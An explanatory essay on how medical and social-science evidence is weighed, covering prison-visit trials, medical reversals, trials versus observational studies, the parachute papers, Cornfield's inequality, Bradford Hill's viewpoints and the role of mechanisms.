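In the 1970s, inmates serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble and describing prison life in frightening detail to deter them from crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, reported that nearly all of the teenagers it followed were still out of trouble three months later, and other states copied the program. But the film had no comparison group, and many teenagers would have stayed out of trouble for three months anyway.

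The criminologist James Finckenauer compared teenagers who visited Rahway prison with others who did not. Over the next six months, 19 of the 46 visitors and 4 of the 35 others committed a new offense. This was weak evidence on its own, since the groups were small and the agencies sending teenagers had not fully followed the random assignment. But Anthony Petrosino and his colleagues later found nine trials of prison-visit programs, conducted between 1967 and 1992 with 946 young people. In the seven with usable figures, the odds of a new offense were about 1.7 times as high after a visit. If 30 percent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 percent would offend after one.

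Researchers still do not know why the visits backfired. The US Justice Department came to discourage the programs, but some continued, and a new television series about them began in 2011.

### How common are reversals?

Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for reversals in randomized trials published in three leading medical journals, mostly between 2003 and 2017. They counted a reversal when a trial showed that an established practice was no better than an earlier or lesser form of care. They found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, or 13 percent. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which had no established use to reverse. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24 percent ended in a reversal.

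*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar survey of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials. Only 495 of the trials tested established practices, so the comparable reversal rate is 13 percent.

Some of these reversals were clearer than others. Doctors used to put tight stockings on stroke patients' legs to prevent blood clots. In a trial of more than 2,500 patients, about 10 percent developed clots with or without the stockings. Adverse events occurred in 5 percent of those who wore them and 1 percent of those who didn't. Heart surgeons had revived bypass surgery on a beating heart after observational studies in the 1990s linked it to better early results. In one later trial, patients who had this operation were more likely to die within five years than those whose hearts were stopped during surgery, but a trial twice as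 large found no difference.

Other entries on the list are doubtful, since a trial may find no clear benefit simply because it was too small. One trial counted as a reversal offered yearly mammograms to women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower in the group offered them, with a margin of error from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. Another trial on the list compared a sleeping pill with therapy and a placebo in only 46 people. When Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list against systematic reviews, they found confirmation for 209 of the 396 reversals, inconclusive reviews for 109, and no review for 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the 24 percent figure to 13 percent.

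These surveys show that reversals occur throughout medicine, and that doctors had adopted hundreds of practices that later failed a trial. But the percentages don't measure how much of ordinary medicine is wrong. Researchers seldom test practices that nobody doubts, so trials concentrate on the more doubtful ones, and leading journals may prefer surprising results.

If the rating systems work, reversals should be rarer among findings that were initially rated high. In 2022, Benjamin Djulbegovic and other researchers tested this using the GRADE ratings of about 200 Cochrane reviews that were later updated. The odds that a rating would change were about twice as high for evidence first rated low or very low as for evidence first rated moderate or high, as GRADE's designers would hope. But the estimated effects did not move more in one direction when ratings rose than when they fell. This second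 comparison was imprecise, so it does not prove that the ratings are uninformative about the size of an effect, but it also gives little support to the idea that poorly rated studies usually exaggerate effects.

### Close on average

Reversals are an argument for randomized trials only if other kinds of study would have given a different answer. Reviewers check this by finding questions that researchers have studied with both trials and observational studies, then dividing the trial result by the observational one. If patients given a treatment have 0.75 times the risk of untreated patients in observational studies and 0.81 times the risk in trials, the "ratio of ratios" is 0.81 ÷ 0.75 = 1.08. A ratio of 1 would mean the two results were the same.

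Cochrane's 2014 review of comparisons between randomized trials and observational studies found a ratio of 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.22. *Randomized controlled trials*, an article about vascular surgery, cites that review as a sign that the belief in the inferiority of observational studies "may be ill-founded". The review's update, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), drew on 34 reviews covering 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies. It again found a ratio of 1.08, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. Twenty-three of the 34 reviews found that the two kinds of study agreed on average. Toews and colleagues rated their evidence "low" on GRADE because many of the reviews had weaknesses and the results varied for unexplained reasons.

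That variation matters more than the average, because estimates can be close on average while many of them are badly wrong. If one observational study doubles the true ratio and another halves it, the errors cancel out and the average is exactly right, but both studies would mislead a doctor.

Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared the two kinds of study on 346 questions about drugs. The overall ratio between their results was 0.95, with a margin of error that included 1, so there was no clear average difference. But for 121 of the questions (35 percent), one kind of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as favorable as the other. The non-randomized studies were more favorable in 65 of these, and the trials in 56. Because the errors went in both directions, subtracting a standard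 amount from every observational result would not correct them.

These figures overstate the bias somewhat. Half of the trials had 100 patients or fewer, and small studies disagree by chance even when they are all sound. The difference was larger than chance would readily explain for 54 questions (15.6 percent), compared with the 5 percent expected if there were no real disagreement. The two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions for 130 questions, but usually one found an effect and the other was inconclusive. They directly contradicted each other in only 4. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, another review of drug research, likewise found no significant difference on average but substantial variation. It did not establish how much of that variation came from bias rather than real differences between the patients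 studied.

Worrall claimed that researchers could do as well by alternating patients between treatments as by drawing lots. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues separately compared randomized trials with experiments in which researchers had some control over who got the drug but did not properly randomize. The randomized trials found effects 19 percent smaller on average. Some of the other experiments let patients or doctors choose the treatment, so the comparison isn't a clean test of alternation. But an orderly procedure that isn't random evidently does not guarantee the same results as randomization.

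### Imitating trials with existing records

Some researchers think the disagreements come mainly from careless observational studies, and that better ones could largely avoid them. In their method, called target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol for a trial, including who could enter, when follow-up would start and which outcomes would count. They then apply it to existing medical records, adjusting for differences between the people who did and did not get the treatment. Hernán's reanalysis of the nurses' data was an early example.

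The largest coordinated test, RCT-DUPLICATE, reported its results in 2023. The researchers used American insurance claims to imitate 32 trials, most of which had already reported. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. These figures describe favorable conditions because, as *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS BETWEEN RANDOMIZED TRIALS* explains, the researchers chose trials whose treatments and main outcomes they could find in claims data.

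Even so, some of the imitations got different results from the original trials. Slides from Harvard Medical / Brigham (2023) include SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin. In the trial, heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease were as common with the drug as with a placebo, with a margin from 11 percent less common to 12 percent more common. In the claims data they appeared to be 19 percent less common with the drug, with a margin from 14 to 24 percent. That margin is narrow enough that a reader with only the claims data would have felt confident that the drug protected the heart.

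Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, gathered a wider and less selective collection of 106 such pairs from 49 studies. The pooled ratio of ratios was 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.58. It rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the imitation was close. (A correction to the paper changed the original figures slightly.) In 83 percent of pairs the ratio fell between 0.70 and 1.43, the range the team chose to separate tolerable differences from large ones. That range is generous, because a drug that had no effect in the trial could appear to prevent 30 percent of heart attacks in the imitation and the two results would still count as agreeing.

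Some warning signs can help a reader judge in advance which studies to trust. One is a mismatch in who was studied. Two studies that imitated trials used records in which nearly 99 percent of the patients were men, compared with 66 percent in the original trials, and both reproduced the trial results poorly. Another is a drug whose effect takes time to appear. But when Wang and colleagues combined the most useful of these signs in a statistical model, it accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well imitations agreed with trials, so such signs can't yet reliably identify the badly wrong estimates.

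These results also call for caution because, in every pair, the trial had been published before the imitation was done, and only about a third of the studies had a public protocol. A researcher who knows the trial's result can keep revising the analysis until it agrees, without intending to cheat. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that avoids this problem because its observational studies, which used routine health records, were published before the trials. Those studies markedly exaggerated the benefits, with a ratio of 1.31 for deaths, although there were only 16 comparisons.

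### LaLonde's test in job training

Economists had tried a similar test decades earlier. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work program offered up to a year of supervised work and training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former drug users and long-term welfare recipients. The organizers randomly assigned about half of the applicants they studied to a control group. Robert LaLonde (1986) replaced that control group with people from national surveys and applied the statistical methods economists used at the time to evaluate programs without a trial, to see whether they would match the trial's result. Researchers now call this design a within-study comparison.

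*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews LaLonde's results. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. The estimates from survey data varied widely, and many suggested that training had greatly reduced earnings. The men's estimates were off because the program and survey groups were so different. Men in the program had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000, and were older, better educated and far more likely to be married. LaLonde also found that the methods that fitted the data best did not come closest to the experimental result, so an analyst without the experiment would have had little help in choosing among them.

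In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied with a method based on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with certain characteristics would be in the program. They kept only the survey members who resembled the trainees. They also limited the data to men whose 1974 earnings were known, so that they could compare two years of past earnings instead of one. The experimental estimate for these men was $1,794, and theirs came close to it. Other methods also come close. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reports an estimate of $1,571 after giving more weight to survey members who resembled the trainees. But the experiment itself was imprecise, with a margin of error from $479 to $3,110, so an estimate could be far from $1,794 and still be consistent with the experiment.

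Imbens and Xu agree that the newer methods give similar estimates once the groups are comparable, but they doubt that those estimates measure the effect of training. They use a placebo test, in which the analyst looks for an effect where none is possible. The men's training began after 1975, so it can't have changed what they earned that year. LaLonde found almost no effect on 1975 earnings when he used the randomized control group, as expected. With the survey groups, even modern methods generally find one, which means that the trainees still differ from the survey members in some way the data don't record. An analyst without the experiment would therefore have had good reason to reject an estimate that happened to be about right. Failing the test indicates a problem but not how far off the estimate is, and an analyst who passes it may still have missed a confounder.

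Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes match an experiment. A 2008 review by Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong of 12 within-study comparisons gives some idea of when. In eight of them, the quasi-experiment (a comparison that imitates random assignment) came close to the randomized result. Three of these used a strict cutoff, such as a test score below which pupils got extra help, and compared people just on either side of it. Three matched whole groups, such as schools, on their earlier results, preferably within the same area. In the other two, the researchers knew almost exactly how people had entered the program. Two more comparisons gave mixed results, and the last two disagreed with the experiment, but both used poorly designed observational studies. LaLonde's comparison had none of these advantages, because the survey members came from all over the country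 and had never applied to the program.

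## Is a trial needed when an effect seems obvious?

Hormones, heart drugs and prison visits changed the outcome for only a small share of the people who received them, so observers could easily mistake other influences for their effects. Other effects are obvious. Nobody asks doctors for a randomized trial to show that pressing on a wound stops bleeding. The best-known argument about whether such treatments need trials began as a joke.

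### The parachute review

In December 2003 the medical journal *BMJ* printed a spoof systematic review, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched the usual databases for randomized trials in which people jumped from more than 100 meters with or without a parachute. They chose death or major injury as the outcome and named the statistical tests they would use, but they found no trials.

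The case for parachutes is therefore purely observational, and Smith and Pell solemnly raised the standard objections to it. People who jump without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than those who use one, so the groups are not comparable. Some people have survived falls of more than 10,000 meters without a parachute, and some parachutists get hurt. Smith and Pell concluded that doctors must either allow common sense in exceptional cases or forbid parachutes outside a proper trial. They invited the most committed advocates of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for a double-blind crossover trial, in which each person would jump once with a parachute and once without.

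With one counterexample, the joke refutes the claim that only randomized trials count as evidence. But the movement's leaders had already rejected that claim, and the joke does not show how many treatments have effects as obvious as a parachute's. Many readers still took it as support for skipping trials. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* (Xu and Prasad, 2022) classified 199 articles that cited the review between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 59 argued that common sense justified using some unproven treatments without a trial, and 41 argued that running or requiring certain trials would be unethical. Only 32 described randomized trials as the gold standard.

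### The parachute trial

Fifteen years after the review, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran the missing trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, randomly assigned. The team expected 99 percent of the backpack group to die or suffer major injuries, and calculated that 14 people would be enough to detect the benefit of a parachute. Only 23 people took part, most of them investigators on the study, and they jumped from aircraft parked on the ground. Nobody in either group was hurt, so the trial found no benefit from parachutes.

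The aircraft were parked, and the participants jumped from an average height of 0.6 meters. The 69 people who did not take part had been sitting in airliners at an average altitude of about 9,100 meters.

The random assignment gave a valid answer for the people in the trial, but nobody who needed a parachute had agreed to enter. Similarly, in medicine, doctors who already believe in a treatment may keep the patients who seem to need it most out of a trial. The remaining patients have less to gain, so a useful treatment may look useless. Yeh and colleagues recommended running trials before a treatment becomes routine, and comparing the patients who join with those who don't.

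Doctors can also use this argument to protect a treatment that doesn't work. Some doctors put stents, small tubes that hold a blood vessel open, into narrowed kidney arteries. When trials found no benefit, defenders replied that doctors had kept the patients who needed stents out of the trials. Xu and Prasad point out that no randomized trial has shown that these stents improve outcomes in any group of patients. The defenders could be right that the excluded patients needed stents, but they would need evidence from such patients to show it.

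### Treatments that doctors have compared to parachutes

In *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018) checked how well the analogy holds. They went through 822 articles that cited the 2003 review, found 35 that likened a specific medical practice to a parachute, and looked for randomized trials of each practice. Xu and Prasad later did the same for 21 claims in more recent articles.

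| | Hayes and colleagues | Xu and Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Practices likened to a parachute | 35 | 21 |
| Practices with at least one trial | 22 | 14 |
| Trials found a benefit | 6 | 5 |
| Trials found no benefit, or harm | 5 | 7 |
| Mixed results | 5 | 2 |
| Trial halted, unfinished or unpublished | 6 | 0 |

Of the 30 claims with results, trials clearly supported 11. The count is rough because some practices appear more than once, and kidney stents account for three of the 12 failures. Even so, a doctor's belief that a treatment is as obviously effective as a parachute seems to be a poor guide to whether it works.

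The successful treatments were also much less effective than parachutes, which prevent more than 99 deaths in every 100 jumps. In the five cases where Hayes and colleagues could calculate the benefit, the treatment helped between 11 and 31 more patients in every 100. The largest gain came from nivolumab, a drug for advanced melanoma, which raised one-year survival from 42 to 73 percent. A doctor who sees one patient survive the year still can't tell whether the drug was responsible, because 42 percent survived without it.

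These counts probably understate how many treatments are like parachutes, with benefits so obvious that no trial is needed. The 13 practices for which Hayes and colleagues found no trial include clearing a blocked airway in an emergency and operating on a bleed that presses on the brain. These are among the best candidates, and their obvious benefit may be why nobody has tested them. Other treatments, such as putting pressure on a wound, are likely missing from the counts because nobody needs to write an article defending them. The figures describe treatments whose value was open to dispute, and for those the parachute analogy usually fails.

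A treatment can also be obviously better than nothing without being better than the alternatives. Worrall listed the removal of an inflamed appendix among treatments that nobody had tested in a randomized trial and presumably nobody ever would. Hayes and colleagues found four trials that compared the operation with antibiotics, two of them older than Worrall's article, and concluded that some patients may be able to avoid surgery. The trials give no reason to doubt that surgery is better than no treatment.

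### When doctors can do without a trial

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to say which effects are obvious enough to accept without a trial. Their argument came from inside the evidence-based medicine movement, since Iain Chalmers had helped to found the Cochrane Collaboration. They argued that a doctor can trust a treatment's effect when it is much larger than the changes that would happen without the treatment, and they compared this to a strong signal against background noise.

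One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within 10 seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of 10 seconds. Glasziou and colleagues counted half a success for the time before treatment, to avoid dividing by zero, and calculated how much faster the bead came out with treatment:

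rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

One success isn't enough to recommend the method, because people tend to report successes and forget failures. But the method worked for 15 children in a series of 19, and Glasziou and colleagues thought this was enough.

They proposed a rule of thumb that chance should produce such a difference less than 1 time in 100 and that the rate ratio should be above 10. They chose 10 because simulations suggested that only implausibly strong confounding could produce ratios larger than about 5 to 10. They admitted that any such threshold is a matter of judgment. The apparent benefit of hormones after menopause fell far below it, with a ratio of about 2.

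Speed counts in this calculation because the rate is measured per unit of time. The normal course of the condition also counts. A bead stays stuck and a cataract slowly gets worse, so a sudden improvement after treatment stands out. Asthma and depression come and go, and patients often seek help at their worst, so many would soon feel better anyway. It is harder still to tell whether a treatment has prevented a stroke, because the patient might never have had one. All three main examples in the article also had a plausible mechanism, although Glasziou and colleagues did not make this part of their rule. The failed bypass operation had one too, so a plausible mechanism can add to the evidence from a large, fast effect but can't substitute for it.

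Insulin meets all of these tests. Without it, people with type 1 diabetes eventually develop ketoacidosis, which was almost always fatal before 1922. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* describes how doctors injected Leonard Thompson, aged 14, with an extract of animal pancreas in January 1922 and gave him a purer version 12 days later. His blood sugar fell, he felt better, and he survived. Six more patients responded well in February. In CEBM's table these seven patients are a case series, at level 4 out of 5. But even if one in five such patients would have improved without insulin, which is a very generous assumption, the chance of all seven improving would be 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Doctors also understood the mechanism, since they were replacing a substance the patients' bodies had stopped making. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common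 misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a randomized control group adds nothing to the evidence when nearly every untreated patient would soon die.

Other claims about diabetes treatment look similar but fail these tests. Two of the articles that Hayes and colleagues examined compared them to parachutes. One claim was that modified insulins control type 1 diabetes better than ordinary insulin, but trials gave mixed results. The other was that any drug that lowers blood sugar also protects the heart, but trials refuted it. Heart attacks occur in only some patients with diabetes, often after many years, and also occur in people without it.

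A drug can have one effect that is obvious and another that is uncertain. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, which doctors gave to 12 people with a particular type of rectal cancer. The tumor became undetectable in all 12, and none had gone on to the usual surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. Tumors like these rarely vanish on their own, so the drug almost certainly removed them. But it takes years of follow-up to find out whether patients who skip the usual treatment live as long as those who receive it.

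### How researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer

Smoking has a large effect on lung cancer, but the effect is otherwise unlike that of a parachute. The cancer takes decades to appear, most smokers never get it, and some people who have never smoked do. Researchers could not assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so they had to build the case from observational studies.

Deaths from lung cancer had risen steeply by the middle of the twentieth century. Doll and Hill (1950) named two possible causes, tobacco and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Cigarette smoking and some kinds of pollution had both increased, so the timing could not show which was responsible. In a case-control study, they compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who did not. Two of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of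 the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer.

Critics objected to the choice of patients and the reliance on memory in earlier studies, so researchers in Britain and the United States ran cohort studies. In the American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, with an uncertainty range of 8.02 to 14.36.

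The statistician Joseph Berkson suggested that the nonsmokers in these studies might be unusually healthy. If so, the gap between smokers and nonsmokers should have narrowed as the studies went on. It widened instead, according to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009).

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had made random assignment a standard part of experiments, raised a harder objection. He proposed that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Researchers could not adjust for a gene that nobody had identified. But in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the link.

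### Cornfield's inequality

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. A share p₁ of smokers carry the gene, and a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers. Smokers will then appear to have a higher risk, by this ratio:

observed relative risk = (1 + p₁(R − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(R − 1))

This ratio can't exceed p₁/p₀, however large R is. It can't exceed R either, and it equals R only if every smoker and no nonsmoker has the gene. To explain a relative risk of 10, the gene must therefore be at least ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and it must multiply the risk of cancer by at least ten. If more than 10 percent of nonsmokers carried the gene, it couldn't explain the result, because more than 100 percent of smokers would have to carry it.

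A gene that just met both minimums would not produce an observed relative risk of 10. If 40 percent of smokers and 4 percent of nonsmokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by 10, the observed relative risk would be (1 + 0.4 × 9) ÷ (1 + 0.04 × 9), or about 3.4. The relative risk would reach 10 if, for example, the gene multiplied the risk by 23.5 and was carried by 80 percent of smokers and 4 percent of nonsmokers.

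In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) defines it as the smallest association that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the whole effect. For a relative risk RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

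A hidden factor could fully explain a relative risk of 10 if its associations with the exposure and the outcome were both about 19.5 (10 + √90). One association could be weaker if the other were stronger, but neither could be below 10. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) applies the same mathematics to Hammond and Horn's result. Even if both associations were 10.73, smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers.

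By contrast, the nurses who took no hormones had a relative risk of heart disease of about 1.67, which gives an E-value of only 2.7. Confounding by wealth and health could plausibly be that strong. But the E-value accounts only for confounding, so it would not have revealed the early heart attacks that the nurses' study missed.

The calculation leaves open whether such a gene exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that these thresholds show how strong a confounder must be, but not how likely it is that one exists. Cornfield and colleagues needed a further premise, which *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes: "no such agent has been found or suggested". They also had other evidence that a gene could not easily explain. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of nonsmokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times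 as common among heavy smokers as among nonsmokers. Studies with different populations and designs also agreed. Tobacco companies went on asking for more proof. Zwahlen acknowledges that Cornfield and colleagues could not fully refute every objection, but thinks they showed that the evidence as a whole was much more likely if smoking caused cancer than if any rival explanation were true.

### Harms that are rare, delayed or new

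An effect is as obvious as a parachute's when people know what would happen without the intervention, the change is many times larger than ordinary variation, it follows quickly, and the mechanism is short and well understood. Researchers can sometimes establish an effect without a trial from its size alone, as they did with smoking. But they had to follow cohorts of many thousands of people for years and record a great many deaths.

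A rare harm can escape notice even when the relative risk is high. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of liver failure tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would expect to see one case every 50 years, and a trial that gave the drug to 5,000 people for a year would expect half a case. Doctors can sometimes detect a rare harm without a trial if it is distinctive and was almost unknown before the drug. They linked the sedative thalidomide to missing limbs in newborn babies this way, but the drug had affected thousands of babies by the time it left the market.

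When a harm appears long after exposure, its cause is harder to trace because other possible causes accumulate in the meantime. A smoker who developed lung cancer in 1950 had also breathed coal smoke and exhaust fumes for decades. The delay also means that many more people are exposed before the first cases appear.

If a harm has never happened, there are no cases to count, so nobody can calculate a rate ratio or an E-value. If the conditions that would cause it are also new, the lack of cases can't show that the harm is unlikely. Of the features that make a parachute's effect obvious, people can study only the mechanism before such a harm occurs.

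## What can knowledge of mechanisms and theory show without a trial?

A mechanism is the parts and processes that produce an effect. Researchers can often study one in laboratories, in animals or with scans before patients receive a treatment. But showing that a mechanism exists is easier than showing that acting on it will do more good than harm.

Laboratory tests leave no doubt that aspirin, for example, makes platelets, the blood cells that start clots, less sticky. Fewer clots should mean fewer heart attacks and strokes, but people also need clots to stop bleeding. In 2009 an international group, the Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration, pooled randomized trials of aspirin. For every 10,000 people who had never had a heart attack or stroke, aspirin prevented about 6 serious events a year and caused about 3 major bleeds. For every 10,000 who had already had one, it prevented about 150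 events a year, far more than the bleeds it caused. The mechanism is the same in both groups, so nobody could have worked out from it alone whether a healthy person should take aspirin.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the 1950 smoking study with Richard Doll, was also the statistician behind the 1948 British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which is often called the first modern randomized trial. Specialists in diseases caused by work could rarely use that method. Speaking to such specialists, Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal:

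- Strength: how large is the difference? Chimney sweeps once died of cancer of the scrotum at about 200 times the rate of workers who did not handle tar or oil.
- Consistency: have other researchers found it in other places and with other methods?
- Specificity: is it limited to particular workers and particular diseases?
- Temporality: did the exposure come first?
- Biological gradient: does the risk rise with the dose?
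- Plausibility: does current biology offer a mechanism?
- Coherence: does the claim fit the other known facts about the disease?
- Experiment: does the disease become rarer when somebody removes the exposure?
- Analogy: has something similar caused similar harm?

Mechanisms matter mainly to plausibility and coherence, and Hill required neither. He pointed out that what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous that passengers on an emigrant ship might catch typhus from vermin on the sick, although body lice do spread the disease. Hill valued laboratory evidence, such as the finding that chemicals in cigarette smoke caused skin cancer in animals, but he did not think a lack of such evidence could cancel out what researchers had observed in people.

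Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could prove a causal claim and that none was indispensable, though textbooks usually call them "criteria", which suggests a checklist. In *Association or causation*, Lucas and McMichael prefer "aid to thought", a description from one of Hill's closest colleagues. Hill thought the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurred, and he accepted that finding out how it did so might take much more research. He also thought the evidence needed depended on the action. Relatively slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked.

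### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, were stricter than Hill. They argued that the health sciences establish causal claims from two kinds of evidence, a difference in outcomes and a mechanism that could explain it. Darby and Williamson, in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, say more cautiously that one "normally" needs both. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A difference in outcomes may be due to confounding, which a known mechanism makes less likely. A mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another may cancel it out, and only outcomes can show whether this has happened.

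Supporters of the thesis point to the history of childbed fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth. At the Vienna General Hospital in 1846, about 11 percent of mothers died in the clinic staffed by doctors and medical students, and about 3 percent in the clinic staffed by midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis realized that the doctors and students often came straight from dissecting corpses. In 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 about 1.3 percent of mothers died in each clinic. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because the "cadaverous particles" he blamed did not fit any accepted theory of disease. Handwashing became standard only after germ theory supplied a mechanism.

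The thesis fits this case well as a description of how doctors behave, but it looks much worse as advice, since women went on dying while doctors waited for an explanation. Defenders can reply that the thesis concerns what is needed to *establish* a claim, and that doctors may act before a claim is established. Handwashing was cheap and its apparent benefit enormous, so Semmelweis's colleagues could have adopted it while still doubting his theory.

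Other cases are harder to reconcile with the thesis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain from 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it works until 1971. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how some of them cause unconsciousness. Advisers to the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. They knew that tobacco tar caused tumors on the skin of mice, but researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical in smoke damages a tumor-suppressing gene at the same places where lung tumors often have mutations.

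The usual defense of the thesis is that doctors need evidence that some mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. Surgeons who watched ether put one patient after another to sleep had such evidence. But a large, well-run trial also provides it, because once researchers have ruled out chance and bias, the treatment must be producing the difference somehow. Read this way, the thesis seldom requires anything beyond a good trial. It matters most when there is strong reason to believe that no mechanism could exist.

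### Appraising mechanisms alongside trials

Even if a mechanism isn't required, evidence about one may still be useful. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2014), Brendan Clarke, Jon Williamson and colleagues objected to ranking such evidence at the bottom, as CEBM does, and proposed that reviewers assess it alongside trials and observational studies. Evidence about mechanisms can help researchers choose a dose or an outcome before a trial, and interpret a surprising result afterward.

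Members of the same group published a handbook in 2018 on how to do this. Reviewers write out the proposed mechanism as a series of links and search for evidence for and against each one. They give more credit to links that several independent methods have confirmed. They also look for mechanisms that might counteract the proposed one. Finally, they combine this assessment with the evidence on outcomes. If a causal claim needs both kinds of support, it can be no better established than the weaker of the two.

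This would take a lot of work, and laboratory studies can mislead as easily as clinical ones. In 2012, scientists who had worked at the drug company Amgen reported that the company had tried to confirm the findings of 53 landmark laboratory studies of cancer and had succeeded with only 6. A reviewer who trusted the original papers would have rated many of those links far too highly.

Jeremy Howick, who worked on CEBM's rankings, had set out a stricter test in 2011 for mechanistic reasoning, in which a doctor infers from a mechanism that a treatment will help patients. He accepted that such reasoning can count as evidence, but only if no step is missing between the treatment and an outcome that patients care about, and the doctor has allowed for other pathways and for the fact that mechanisms do not always operate. Few arguments pass this test. Doctors knew that the heart-rhythm drugs tested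 in CAST reduced extra heartbeats, for instance, but they assumed that this would lead to fewer deaths.

Knowing every step of a mechanism can still give only weak grounds for expecting a treatment to work. If a treatment depends on five steps, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working as expected, the chance that all five will work is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance of a benefit is lower still if the treatment also has effects that offset it. For example, Benjamin Spock's best-selling childcare book repeated the old advice against laying babies on their backs, warning that they might choke if they vomited. The advice was dangerous, and the plausible reasoning behind it ignored the other effects of sleeping face down.

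Clarke and colleagues disagree with Howick less than they seem to. They mostly want to use mechanisms to help interpret data on outcomes, while Howick's warnings are about using mechanisms to predict outcomes that nobody has measured. A doctor could accept both positions and conclude that a known mechanism makes a good trial more convincing but can rarely replace one. For example, a laboratory can measure how many particles a mask stops but not how people will wear it.

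### What does one positive trial of homeopathy mean?

Homeopathy is a useful test of how far plausibility should affect the reading of a trial. Homeopaths dilute a substance repeatedly and believe this makes it more potent. In a common preparation, labeled 30C, they dilute it a hundredfold thirty times, which leaves 1 part in 10⁶⁰. If they started with a mole of the substance, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules, about 0.6 of a molecule would remain on average after twelve dilutions, and the chance that even one remained after thirty would be about 6 in 10³⁷. For the remedy to work, water would have to keep some lasting trace of what it once contained, and bodies would have to respond to it.

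Bayes' theorem shows how a trial should change someone's confidence in such a treatment:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × (chance of this result if the treatment works ÷ chance of this result if it doesn't)

Suppose a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5 percent chance of a false positive. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The effect on a person's confidence depends on where they started:

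| Probability before any trial | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 percent | 2.5 percent |

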